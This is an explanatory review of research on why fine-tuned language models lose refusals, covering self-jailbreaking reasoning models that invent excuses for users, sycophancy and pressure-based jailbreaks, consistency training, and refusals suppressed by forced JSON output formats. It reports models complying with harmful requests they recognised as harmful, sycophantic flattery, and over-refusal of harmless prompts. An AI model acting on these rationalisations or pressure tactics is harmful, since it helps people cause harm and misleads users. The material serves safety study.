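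However, Guo and colleagues took the second measurement after refusals had collapsed. Sharpness calculated from a set of target refusals tends to rise when those refusals become less likely, so the collapse may have caused the increase.

Another of their experiments has a similar weakness. They copied the final layer's activations from the safe version of Llama into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the reply begins, and restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. But a model chooses its first token directly from those activations, so copying them would have worked almost as well if the damage had occurred much earlier in the network.

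A simpler account builds on a 2025 argument by Qi and other colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I'm sorry" or finishing a recipe after writing the first step. Instruction datasets are full of replies that get straight to the point, so training on them could undo refusals by changing only the opening.

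The predictions of this account hold up fairly well. Zhang and colleagues found that risky examples changed the models' predictions most in the opening tokens of replies to harmful requests, while safe examples changed little anywhere. Guo and colleagues forced the fine-tuned Llama models to begin their replies with an apology, without retraining them. This reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. The second result fits the account less well, because the model still helped with about a third of the requests after apologising. Perhaps a model needs many examples of refusals before it learns how to continue one.

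### Models that talk themselves into it

The opening of the reply can't fully explain weakened refusals in a model that reasons at length before answering. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open-weight models before and after further training on maths, code or science problems. The models complied with under 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and between 60% and 95% after it. The threshold for a successful attack was fairly low, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), but it was the same before and after training.

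The reasoning models often invented an excuse for the user. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical or that the user was writing a story. Such excuses appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks.

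When asked, the models labelled between 95% and 99% of the requests as unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, they had also written in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach searched the training data of one model, s1.1, for typical phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none, so the model hadn't simply copied the excuses from that data.

To test whether the excuses had any effect, researchers replaced each excuse in 102 cases with another sentence the model might have written at that point. The excuses raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. When the researchers artificially increased perceived harm right after an excuse, the model refused more often.

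This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction. They measured perceived harm before the reply began, and so before the model had done any reasoning, whereas Yong and Bach found that it fell during the reasoning.

Still, the excuses can't explain everything. Many successful attacks involved no excuses, and in a later experiment a model with some safety training still made excuses but then refused. A general increase in compliance seems to come first, and the excuses then add to it. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the problem either. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses reasoning to improve refusals, but it trains the model on how to reason about harmful requests, which training on maths problems does not do.

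### Post-training, fine-tuning and obedience

A developer's full post-training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, often in the same run, so these experiments don't show that developers make their models more dangerous by turning them into assistants. After this training, the models started the experiments with low rates of harmful compliance, under 5% for Yong and Bach and 6% to 7% for Guo and colleagues. These rates are only indirect evidence that post-training reduces harmful compliance, because they don't measure how much it changed the models.

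Results also depend on the test. Guo and colleagues ran a released model on requests from StrongREJECT, the test that Yong and Bach used, and it resisted only 45% of them. The two teams may have used different models, and they used different judges. After extra safety training, Guo and colleagues' model resisted 90% of the requests, and its safety score on a second set of prompts, taken from real conversations, rose from 16 to 64. Bai and colleagues' older comparison of assistants trained with and without harmlessness data also suggests that safety training reduces harmful responses.

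Orgad and colleagues examined a series of checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. The weights needed for harmful replies became gradually easier to separate from those needed for ordinary skills, especially once the model began learning from preferences between better- and worse-behaved replies. Learning to follow instructions apparently wasn't enough to produce this separation, since Mistral 7B Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed none once they had disabled its refusals.

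Customers usually fine-tune a model on instruction data alone. The model's system card describes the version they started from, and nobody is required to write one for the fine-tuned version. So the customer may be the only one able to notice that refusals have weakened, and will often have tested only the task at hand.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examined general obedience to instructions in models that read a document and write questions and answers about it as training data for other models. If the document contained a passage that looked like an instruction, the model answering the questions tended to obey it. When the planted instruction conflicted with the task, larger models obeyed it more often than smaller ones.

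Some of the planted passages were templates for refusing. A model that obeyed one would be both following instructions and refusing, so skill at following instructions shouldn't be used as a measure of willingness to cause harm. The two problems also have different remedies. Alimaskina and colleagues used a simple filter to remove suspicious passages before the model read them, which cut the rate of obedience to planted passages from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all of the legitimate text. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken the refusals the model has learned.

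### What repairs recover and what they cost

The easiest fix is to include some safety examples in the training data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from its Qwen starting point on the original 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 examples that reasoned about harmful requests using a written policy. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as s1.1 on difficult science and maths questions. In about 37% of its safe replies, the model still made an excuse for the user in its reasoning but refused anyway.

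Guo and colleagues restored their models' safety by training them on a small number of safety examples. Ten examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models that had trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough for models that had trained on 5,000. General test scores mostly held steady or rose. The exceptions were the fully fine-tuned models that had earlier trained on about 10,000 safety examples. Their accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell by about 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

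Such small numbers are somewhat suspicious, because the models may have learned to refuse more requests of every kind. General test scores wouldn't show this, and Guo and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

*DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into a maths dataset and fine-tuned three small open models on the result. Larger gains in safety generally came with more refusals of the innocent prompts in XSTest. This pattern is consistent with a lasting trade-off, although better examples might soften it. The quality of the safety data also mattered. A small amount of data from Aegis sharply reduced attack success, but adding more from BeaverTails made the models less safe. The proportion of safety data is therefore a poor measure of how well a model is protected.

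Filtering the training data avoids teaching the model new refusals. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the riskiest 20% and trained on the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from their results on DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Before | All 10,000 examples | Riskiest 20% removed | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 86% |
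| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% | 67% |

(The published figures for Qwen2.5 on Dolly look unreliable, because the row without filtering is identical to one for Llama 3.) Training on less data doesn't fully explain the benefit, since an older filter that also removed 20% of the examples lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca by only 3.5 points. But a model that complies with 60% of harmful requests hasn't been usefully repaired, and on Dolly the newer filter left the rates for all the models far above where they started.

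Filtering 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. It requires access to the model's activations, so a customer who can use the model only through a company's service would have to rely on the company to do the filtering. Losing useful examples may be a larger drawback, because the filter mostly discards long answers to open questions, and a customer who wants a model that gives full, thoughtful answers may need those.

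Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful replies before fine-tuning models on Dolly. After fine-tuning, Llama's average harmfulness score was 0.04 with pruning and 0.30 without it. Pruning helped the largest Qwen model much less, with a score of 0.15 instead of 0.22. The pruned models also became more cautious, followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about money.

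## Does reducing sycophancy change resistance to jailbreaks?

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user against the model's independent judgment. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Developers usually reduce sycophancy with more training, which can also alter the model's refusals.

Experiments so far don't show that making a model less sycophantic reliably changes how often it refuses harmful requests. There is clearer evidence that training a model to be more sycophantic weakens its refusals, particularly when the user pleads or flatters. Almost all of these results come from open models that researchers modified.

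### Two predictions

One prediction is that a less sycophantic model will refuse harmful requests more often. Someone making a harmful request may add that a good assistant would trust them. A model that gives in to such pressure on a factual question may also give in when the request is dangerous. Reducing sycophancy could then strengthen refusals even for requests that safety training never covered. The reasoning models that invented innocent excuses for their users fit this idea, because they could label nearly all the requests as unsafe when asked.

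The other prediction is that correcting one trait will disturb another. Training on a hundred everyday instructions was enough to undo most refusals in Llama and Qwen models, and training a model to disagree with its user could do the same without anyone noticing.

The two traits may also have little to do with each other. Telling a user that their business plan is bad requires judging the plan, while refusing a harmful request requires recognising the harm and withholding the answer.

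### Supplying sycophancy so that the weights learn less of it

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, ran the most direct test. They used the base versions of three Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. To find sycophancy inside each model they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that redescribes a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The experiment had five steps:

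1. Each model answered 1,400 requests twice, once with instructions to be sycophantic and once with instructions to be independent. The requests covered seven situations, including bad plans, false facts, questionable conduct and harmful requests.
2. For each feature, the team subtracted its activation on the independent answer from its activation on the sycophantic one. The feature with the largest average difference became the sycophancy feature.
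3. They checked that the feature affected behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it turned 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent.
4. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies and 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. During this training they added the feature to the model's activations at a chosen strength, β.
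5. They removed the added feature and tested the model.

Adding sycophancy in order to reduce it sounds backwards. The idea is that the weights have less to learn if something else already supplies part of what the training examples call for. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, in which the amount of sycophancy left in the weights is

[w × (target − β) + ρ × starting amount] / (w + ρ)

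where w is how strongly training pulls towards the examples and ρ is how strongly the weights resist change. Suppose the starting amount is 0, the target is 10, w is 3 and ρ is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves 7.5 in the weights. With β = 4 it leaves 4.5, and with β = −4 it leaves 10.5.

The real models behaved roughly like this at low strengths. Averaged over strengths of 1, 2 and 5, subtracting the feature during training left the 2B model 36.8 points more sycophantic than adding it did. The difference was 41.0 points in the 35B model but only 6.5 in the 9B. Three randomly chosen features per model produced smaller differences, some in the opposite direction. At higher strengths the choice of feature mattered less, and random features could reduce sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the sycophancy feature did.

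### Direct refusals barely followed

The team measured sycophancy as the share of replies to 400 prompts that another model judged excessively flattering or validating. They measured refusal on 296 clearly harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test. A reply that gave usable help counted as compliance even if it came with a warning. The table compares models trained with the feature at strength 5 with models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same sycophantic data.

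| Model | Sycophancy | Direct refusal | Change in number of refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 2B | −43.0 points | −7.1 points | 21 fewer of 296 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −53.5 points | +1.7 points | 5 more of 296 |

In the 9B model, a strength of 40 reduced sycophancy substantially and refusals slightly. Making the models more sycophantic didn't change refusals consistently either. Refusals stayed the same in the 9B model, rose a little in the 35B and fell modestly in the 2B.

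Five extra refusals could easily be chance, especially with only one training seed. Random features also matched or beat the sycophancy feature's effect on direct refusal, so even a real gain wouldn't show that lower sycophancy caused it. The lack of a clear link is more surprising because the sycophancy test included 57 harmful requests, for which the independent answer was to keep to safety limits.

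The 2B model's results are poor evidence for any general rule, because the direction of the change depended on the strength setting. Its loss of 7.1 points at strength 5 fits the second prediction, that fixing sycophancy disturbs refusals. But when Wang and colleagues doubled the strength to 10, the model refused 75.7% of direct requests, compared with 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Developers therefore have good reason to test refusals at whatever setting they end up using.

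### Refusals under pressure

Wang and colleagues then sent the same 296 requests with a mild kind of jailbreak added. Each request ended with one of four fixed pleas, which used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to answer. In one, the user said a refusal would feel like a betrayal.

| Model | Version | Direct refusal | Refusal under pressure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2B | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% |
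| 2B | Sycophantic training | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Same, feature at strength 10 | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Sycophantic training | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Same, feature at strength 80 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Sycophantic training | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Same, feature at strength 30 | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Sycophantic training cut refusals under pressure by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the three models. Supplying the feature recovered 57% of the loss in the 9B model and 95% in the 35B model, and raised refusals in the 2B model above their level before training.

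The base models refused more often when the user applied pressure. Most of the endings used to apply it mentioned refusing, which may have made the requests look suspicious. After sycophantic training, the two larger models refused less often under pressure than when asked directly. Their direct refusals fell by eight to nine points, and their refusals under pressure fell about three times as far. This is the best evidence here that sycophancy and harmful compliance are connected.

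The evidence that the feature repairs the damage is weaker. Wang and colleagues call the settings they used for it exploratory, and these were stronger than those in the direct test. The strength of 30 was outside the range where they had seen no obvious deterioration in the 35B model's answers, although only 2% of that version's replies to the sycophancy prompts were repetitive or unclear. They also didn't compare the sycophancy feature with random features under pressure, so a random one might have worked as well.

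A general increase in refusals could explain much of the 2B model's recovery, because its refusals of direct requests rose even more than its refusals under pressure. To separate the two effects, the team looked only at requests that both versions refused when asked directly. Among these, supplying the feature reduced harmful help under pressure by 12.6 points in the 2B model, 12.2 in the 9B and 23.0 in the 35B, so the models did become more resistant to pressure. But the experiment didn't include acceptable requests, so it couldn't detect whether the models also refused more of those.

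### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

A sycophantic answer and a successful jailbreak can be seen as the same kind of failure. In both cases, the model responds well to a plain prompt but badly once someone adds an opinion, a plea or a fictional scenario. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the plain one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Output matching collects the model's own reply to the plain prompt and fine-tunes it to give that reply to the wrapped prompt. Activation matching ignores the reply and works on how the model processes the prompt. It minimises the average of

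(activation on the wrapped prompt − original activation on the plain prompt)²

over every layer and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Neither method teaches the model a new behaviour, so both depend on the model handling the plain prompt well to begin with.

For sycophancy, the team added a user's stated preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in role-play, extra text or long lists of innocent requests, and kept the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. They trained separate models for the two problems. The table shows failure rates, so lower is better.

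| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash: before | Outputs | Activations | Gemma 3 27B: before | Outputs | Activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Trained against sycophancy* | | | | | | |
| Sycophantic answers | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 32.2% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| *Trained against jailbreaks* | | | | | | |
| Attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.5% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
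| Over-refusal, WildJailbreak | 1.9% | 26.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 10.6% | 0.0% |

Output matching nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Those prompts deliberately resemble jailbreaks, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be lower. Irpan and colleagues point out that some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less, and that they hadn't included training examples of acceptable requests, as developers normally would.

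Activation matching caused less over-refusal but usually reduced attack success by less. Its best result was on the older Gemma 2 27B, where attack success on ClearHarm fell from 71.3% to 13.5% and over-refusal didn't rise on either test. That fits the view that better training can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness, though the two over-refusal tests had only 191 prompts in total.

Irpan and colleagues never tested whether the models trained against sycophancy had become harder to jailbreak, or whether the models trained against jailbreaks had become less sycophantic, though the paper's title could suggest that the same training fixes both problems. There is little reason to assume either effect. Training a model to ignore an opinion about a multiple-choice question gives it no examples of refusing. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to ignore too much. A user's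 mention that they want to hurt someone is added context too, and the model should take it into account.

Training against sycophancy can even increase it. When the team used direct preference optimisation on the same kind of prompts, Gemini's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 14% to 27%.

### Learning from the model's own replies

Output matching trains on replies collected in advance, and a model may learn their wording without learning to ignore wrappers in general. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model write a fresh reply to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each token of that reply. Training reduces

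log(probability from the model being trained, wrapped prompt) − log(probability from the frozen copy, plain prompt)

Suppose a role-play prompt leads the model to begin with "Sure" 60% of the time, while the frozen copy would do so 1% of the time. The difference in log-probability is log(60), or about 4.1, so training pushes hard against that opening. If both began with "Sure" equally often, the difference would be zero.

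The researchers also ran a tougher jailbreak test, in which they trained an attacker model separately against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. They ran both the sycophancy and the jailbreak experiments on two of their models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | Fixed replies | Own replies | gpt-oss-20b: before | Fixed replies | Own replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
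| *Trained against sycophancy* | | | | | | |
| Sycophantic answers | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| *Trained against jailbreaks* | | | | | | |
| Attack success, trained attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instructions followed, IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

(For fixed replies on Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives an attack success rate of about 4%, not the 12.0% in its results table. The new method does better on either figure.)

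The new method roughly halved sycophancy and stopped almost every jailbreak, but "minimal capability degradation" understates the losses from training against jailbreaks. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell by 8 points in Qwen3-8B, 12 in gpt-oss-20b and 16 in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 57.1% to 37.9%. These models became more harmless but noticeably less helpful. Training against sycophancy lowered scores less, and gpt-oss-20b stayed within about seven points of its original scores.

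Han and colleagues also trained separate models to reduce sycophancy and to resist jailbreaks, but they didn't test either group on the other problem. Doing so would have taken little extra work, because they already had two models trained for each problem and both sets of test prompts.

### Warm models

Developers of companion and counselling apps often want a warm model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had 3,667 replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

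The warm models made factual errors more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so the loss of accuracy wasn't just a side effect of fine-tuning.

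On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the warm and original models refused at similar rates. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results after sycophantic training, but the two experiments differed in important ways. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals in the training data, also rewritten to be warm, so that the models wouldn't unlearn them. They trained the four open models with LoRA, which tends to disturb refusals less than adjusting every weight. They also added expressions of sadness and mistaken beliefs to the factual questions but reported no such test for harmful requests. In Wang and colleagues' larger models, most of the damage appeared only when the user applied pressure.

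Warmth training did change how often some models declined ordinary questions. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". On medical questions, the count fell from 633 to 50 in Llama 70B and from 708 to 56 in Llama 8B. It rose from 60 to 91 in Mistral Small and barely changed in GPT-4o. Llama 70B's count rose to 710 after cold training, so the fall seems to come from the warmth.

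Refusing fewer medical questions could be an improvement, since most of them probably deserved an answer. But the warm models also gave wrong medical answers more often. A user who once got "I can't advise on that" might now get a kind but mistaken reply, which a test of harmful requests wouldn't detect.

A later study, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), did find that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak and more likely to produce harmful output. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem across four models by changing the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies. This suggests that the damage comes less from warmth itself than from training examples that always pair warmth with giving people what they want.

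### Deployed models

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on the company's own sycophancy test, where lower is better: 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, and 0.040 for the version that reasons. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

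GPT-5 without reasoning resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o. It was much less sycophantic, but its resistance to jailbreaks showed no obvious change, much as in the 35B Qwen model. However, GPT-5 also had new safety training and many other changes. Anti-sycophancy training could have weakened its refusals while safe-completion training strengthened them, leaving little net change in the published figures.

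Outside researchers can't separate these effects because they can't retrain GPT-5 with one part of its training removed. OpenAI could do so by training two versions of a model that differ only in their anti-sycophancy training. It would then need to test both versions on harmful requests, with and without pressure, and on acceptable requests to check for over-refusal.

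## Does forcing a fixed output format weaken refusals?

Software that uses a language model often needs replies it can read automatically, such as a customer's name, order number and complaint in three labelled fields. A developer can guarantee that layout without retraining the model, by blocking every token that would break it. If this blocks the words the model normally uses to begin a refusal, the model can't refuse in its usual way.

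A badly designed format can weaken refusals, and developers can largely prevent this by allowing a refusal within the format. It isn't clear how often the problem occurs in ordinary products, because researchers have rarely sent the same harmful requests to a model with and without an enforced format. The closest experiments involve models that operate other software, and in most of them the models refused less reliably than in conversation.

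### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, a model can choose only tokens that a set format allows. The developer describes the format in a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value that goes in each. Most schemas describe JSON, which encloses the fields in braces. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the general procedure:

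1. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that separates valid text from invalid text.
2. Before each new token, the software works out which tokens could continue the reply without breaking the rules.
3. The model calculates a probability for every token it knows, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 100%.
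5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the reply and returns to step 2 until the reply is complete.

The rescaling in step 4 is

new probability of token t = m(t) × p(t) / Σ m(j) × p(j)

where p is the model's own probability, m is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum covers all tokens. If the only allowed tokens had probabilities of 6% and 2%, they would now have 75% and 25%. It makes no difference that the model originally considered both unlikely.

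Forcing a fixed output format doesn't modify the model, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) points out. Any effect on refusals therefore disappears when the developer stops enforcing the format.

### When the schema has no room for a refusal

Suppose a home-repair app requires the model to answer in a schema with a title and a list of steps, and a user asks for something dangerous. The model assigns 90% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 10% to an opening brace, but the schema allows only the brace.

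| First token | Model's probability | After blocking | After rescaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening of a refusal | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Opening brace | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Forcing the format makes every reply start with a brace. Without the forced format, one reply in ten started that way, and the model was most likely to comply in those replies. With the brace forced, it continues much as it would have in them. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that a refusal usually shows in the first few tokens. Blocking a single token can therefore remove most refusals.

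The model may still refuse inside a text field, for example by writing "I can't help with this" as the first step. Suppose it does so in 60% of the replies that open with a brace. If 10% of replies open with a brace without the schema and all of them do with it, the model helps with 4% of such requests without the schema (40% of 10%) and 40% with it. If the schema accepts only numbers or a fixed set of options, the model can't write a refusal, though it might fill the fields with useless values.

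These numbers are invented, and a real model might do better. Developers usually also ask for JSON in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to put a refusal inside the JSON.

### Leaving room for a refusal

One remedy is to let the schema accept either an answer, such as a list of steps, or a single field that explains why the model declined. Google's *Structured outputs* guide shows how to write an either-or choice, using a spam filter that returns different fields for spam and for other messages. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide advises developers to tell the model what to return when an input doesn't suit the task, such as empty fields or a fixed sentence. Otherwise the model may invent values to fill the schema.

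Adding a refusal option to the schema doesn't guarantee that the model will use it as often as it would have refused in free text. Suppose the model gives 80% probability to refusing in ordinary prose, 5% to the schema's refusal option and 15% to an answer. Blocking the prose leaves only the last two, which rescale to 25% and 75%, so the refusal rate falls from 85% to 25%.

Companies can avoid this problem by letting refusals bypass the schema. OpenAI returns them in a separate field called "refusal", because a refusal need not fit the developer's format. The sample reply in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* has a one-sentence apology in this field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide says that a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the response's text may not match the format. The stop reason is then listed as "refusal". Anthropic also exempts Claude's reasoning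 from the required format, so the model can consider a request freely before writing JSON.

Google handles blocked content differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a request that its filters block fails with an error code and returns no content. But the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and only the protections against the worst harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. A developer who uses Gemini would therefore be wise to include a refusal option in the schema too.

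Developers still have to check for refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss them. A program might also mistake a refusal for a formatting error and retry automatically. If the model has a 4% chance of complying each time, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one harmful reply to about 18%.

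Anthropic says that Claude keeps its safety properties when it produces structured output. The way its interface handles refusals makes this plausible, but the interface can only deliver a refusal if the model produces one. Testing whether a schema makes refusals rarer requires comparing refusal rates with and without the schema.

### What researchers have measured

A good test would send each harmful request to the same model in three ways: with no set format, with a request for JSON in the prompt, and with the format enforced by blocking tokens that would break it. This would separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 come close to running this test on the schemas that ordinary developers use. Security research such as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) shows that people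 can misuse format controls to obtain harmful output.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, ran a similar comparison on harmless requests. The models had to choose a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service, or answer "None" if no tool fit. Each of the 200 questions appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable tools. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean. Both the prompt and the enforced format always allowed "None".

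Even so, in four of the six combinations of model and language, the models declined correctly less often under the enforced format than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 points. None of the six clearly improved. When a tool was needed, accuracy rose in every case. A developer who tested only those questions would see a more helpful system and miss the drop in correct refusals.

Lee also compared the enforced format with free writing cut off after one line. For the smallest model in English, the format raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct "None" answers from 59.0% to 35.5%. In Korean, correct "None" answers rose from 44.0% to 63.5%. Much of the gain from enforcement came from replacing unreadable output. Across the experiment, enforcement corrected 698 "None" answers, 545 of which had previously contained no readable answer.

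The damage grew steeply once the format blocked more than about 48% of the probability. Below that, there was no clear relationship between the damage and the amount blocked. The home-repair example, with 90% blocked, would be well above that level. But these were small models deciding whether a tool was relevant, and a large model's safety refusals might be harder to weaken.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used harmful requests but varied the format of the model's input, not its output. Developers normally describe the available tools in a JSON schema. Pan and colleagues rewrote these descriptions as plain text, keeping each tool's name, purpose and inputs.

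One experiment measured how often a harmful request produced a stronger internal refusal signal than a harmless one, where chance is 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 92.7% in ordinary chat and 74.0% with schema descriptions. Plain text brought it back up to 88.5%. Keeping the schema but replacing its meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 77.6%, so the layout seems to have caused most of the drop.

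They then had four models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it, once with schema descriptions and once with plain text. The test had 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy figures, assuming each request counts equally.

| Model | Harmful refused: schema | Harmful refused: plain text | Harmless handled correctly: schema | Harmless handled correctly: plain text |
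|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 72.2% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 73.3% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 70.5% | 79.5% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 57.4% | 57% | 87% |
| **Average** | **45.0%** | **70.6%** | **85%** | **89%** |

With the schema, GPT-5.4 mini was probably blocking too many requests of every kind, since it mishandled about 43% of the harmless ones. That would explain why it looks like an exception, refusing fewer harmful requests with plain text. Plain text improved overall accuracy in all four models, though Llama's extra refusals came with more mistakes on harmless requests.

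This is good evidence that formatting alone can affect refusals. It doesn't show what happens when software blocks tokens in the reply, and an app that only needs a customer's details in JSON may not give the model any tools.

Other studies compared what models write with what they do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models often used a tool to carry out requests they had refused in chat, up to 66% of them. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The models in that study could choose whether to call a tool, so a model can act on a harmful request even when it is free to refuse.

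However, tools change more than the format, because they also signal to the model that it is expected to act. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. The gap between words and actions therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of an output schema.

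### Training on formatted examples

Constrained decoding affects only the replies a developer turns it on for. But training on formatted examples changes the model's weights, so its effect can carry over to replies in any format.

The idea that some formats are riskier to train on goes back to 2024, when Luxi He and colleagues picked out lists and maths problems as training examples. A model trained on 100 of their selected examples complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on random examples. Lists may be risky because harmful instructions are often written as numbered steps, so training a model to write lists may also make it more likely to give such instructions.

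Format may be only part of the explanation. The riskiest examples that Zhang and colleagues found in Dolly tended to have long replies, and lists tend to be long too, so length could account for some of the earlier result. Neither team trained models on the same answers with and without list formatting, which would have separated the effect of format from that of length.

The JSON steering experiments by Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence that format itself has an effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action. If so, a developer could weaken refusals by training on many examples of successful tool calls and few of declined ones. Training on refusals may help correct this. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* found that fine-tuning on plain-text refusals sometimes reduced harmful tool calls as well, but one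 Llama model then made only 80.7% of the harmless calls.

### Whether the format makes the model more helpful

A fixed format makes a reply easier for software to read, but the contents may be wrong. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on extracting information from documents. In one subject area, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of the fields passed the accuracy check.

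Enforcing a format can improve accuracy or reduce it. Geng and colleagues found gains of up to 4%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement reduced accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who accepted weaker refusals to get output in a fixed format from that Llama model could end up with a system that was both less safe and less useful.

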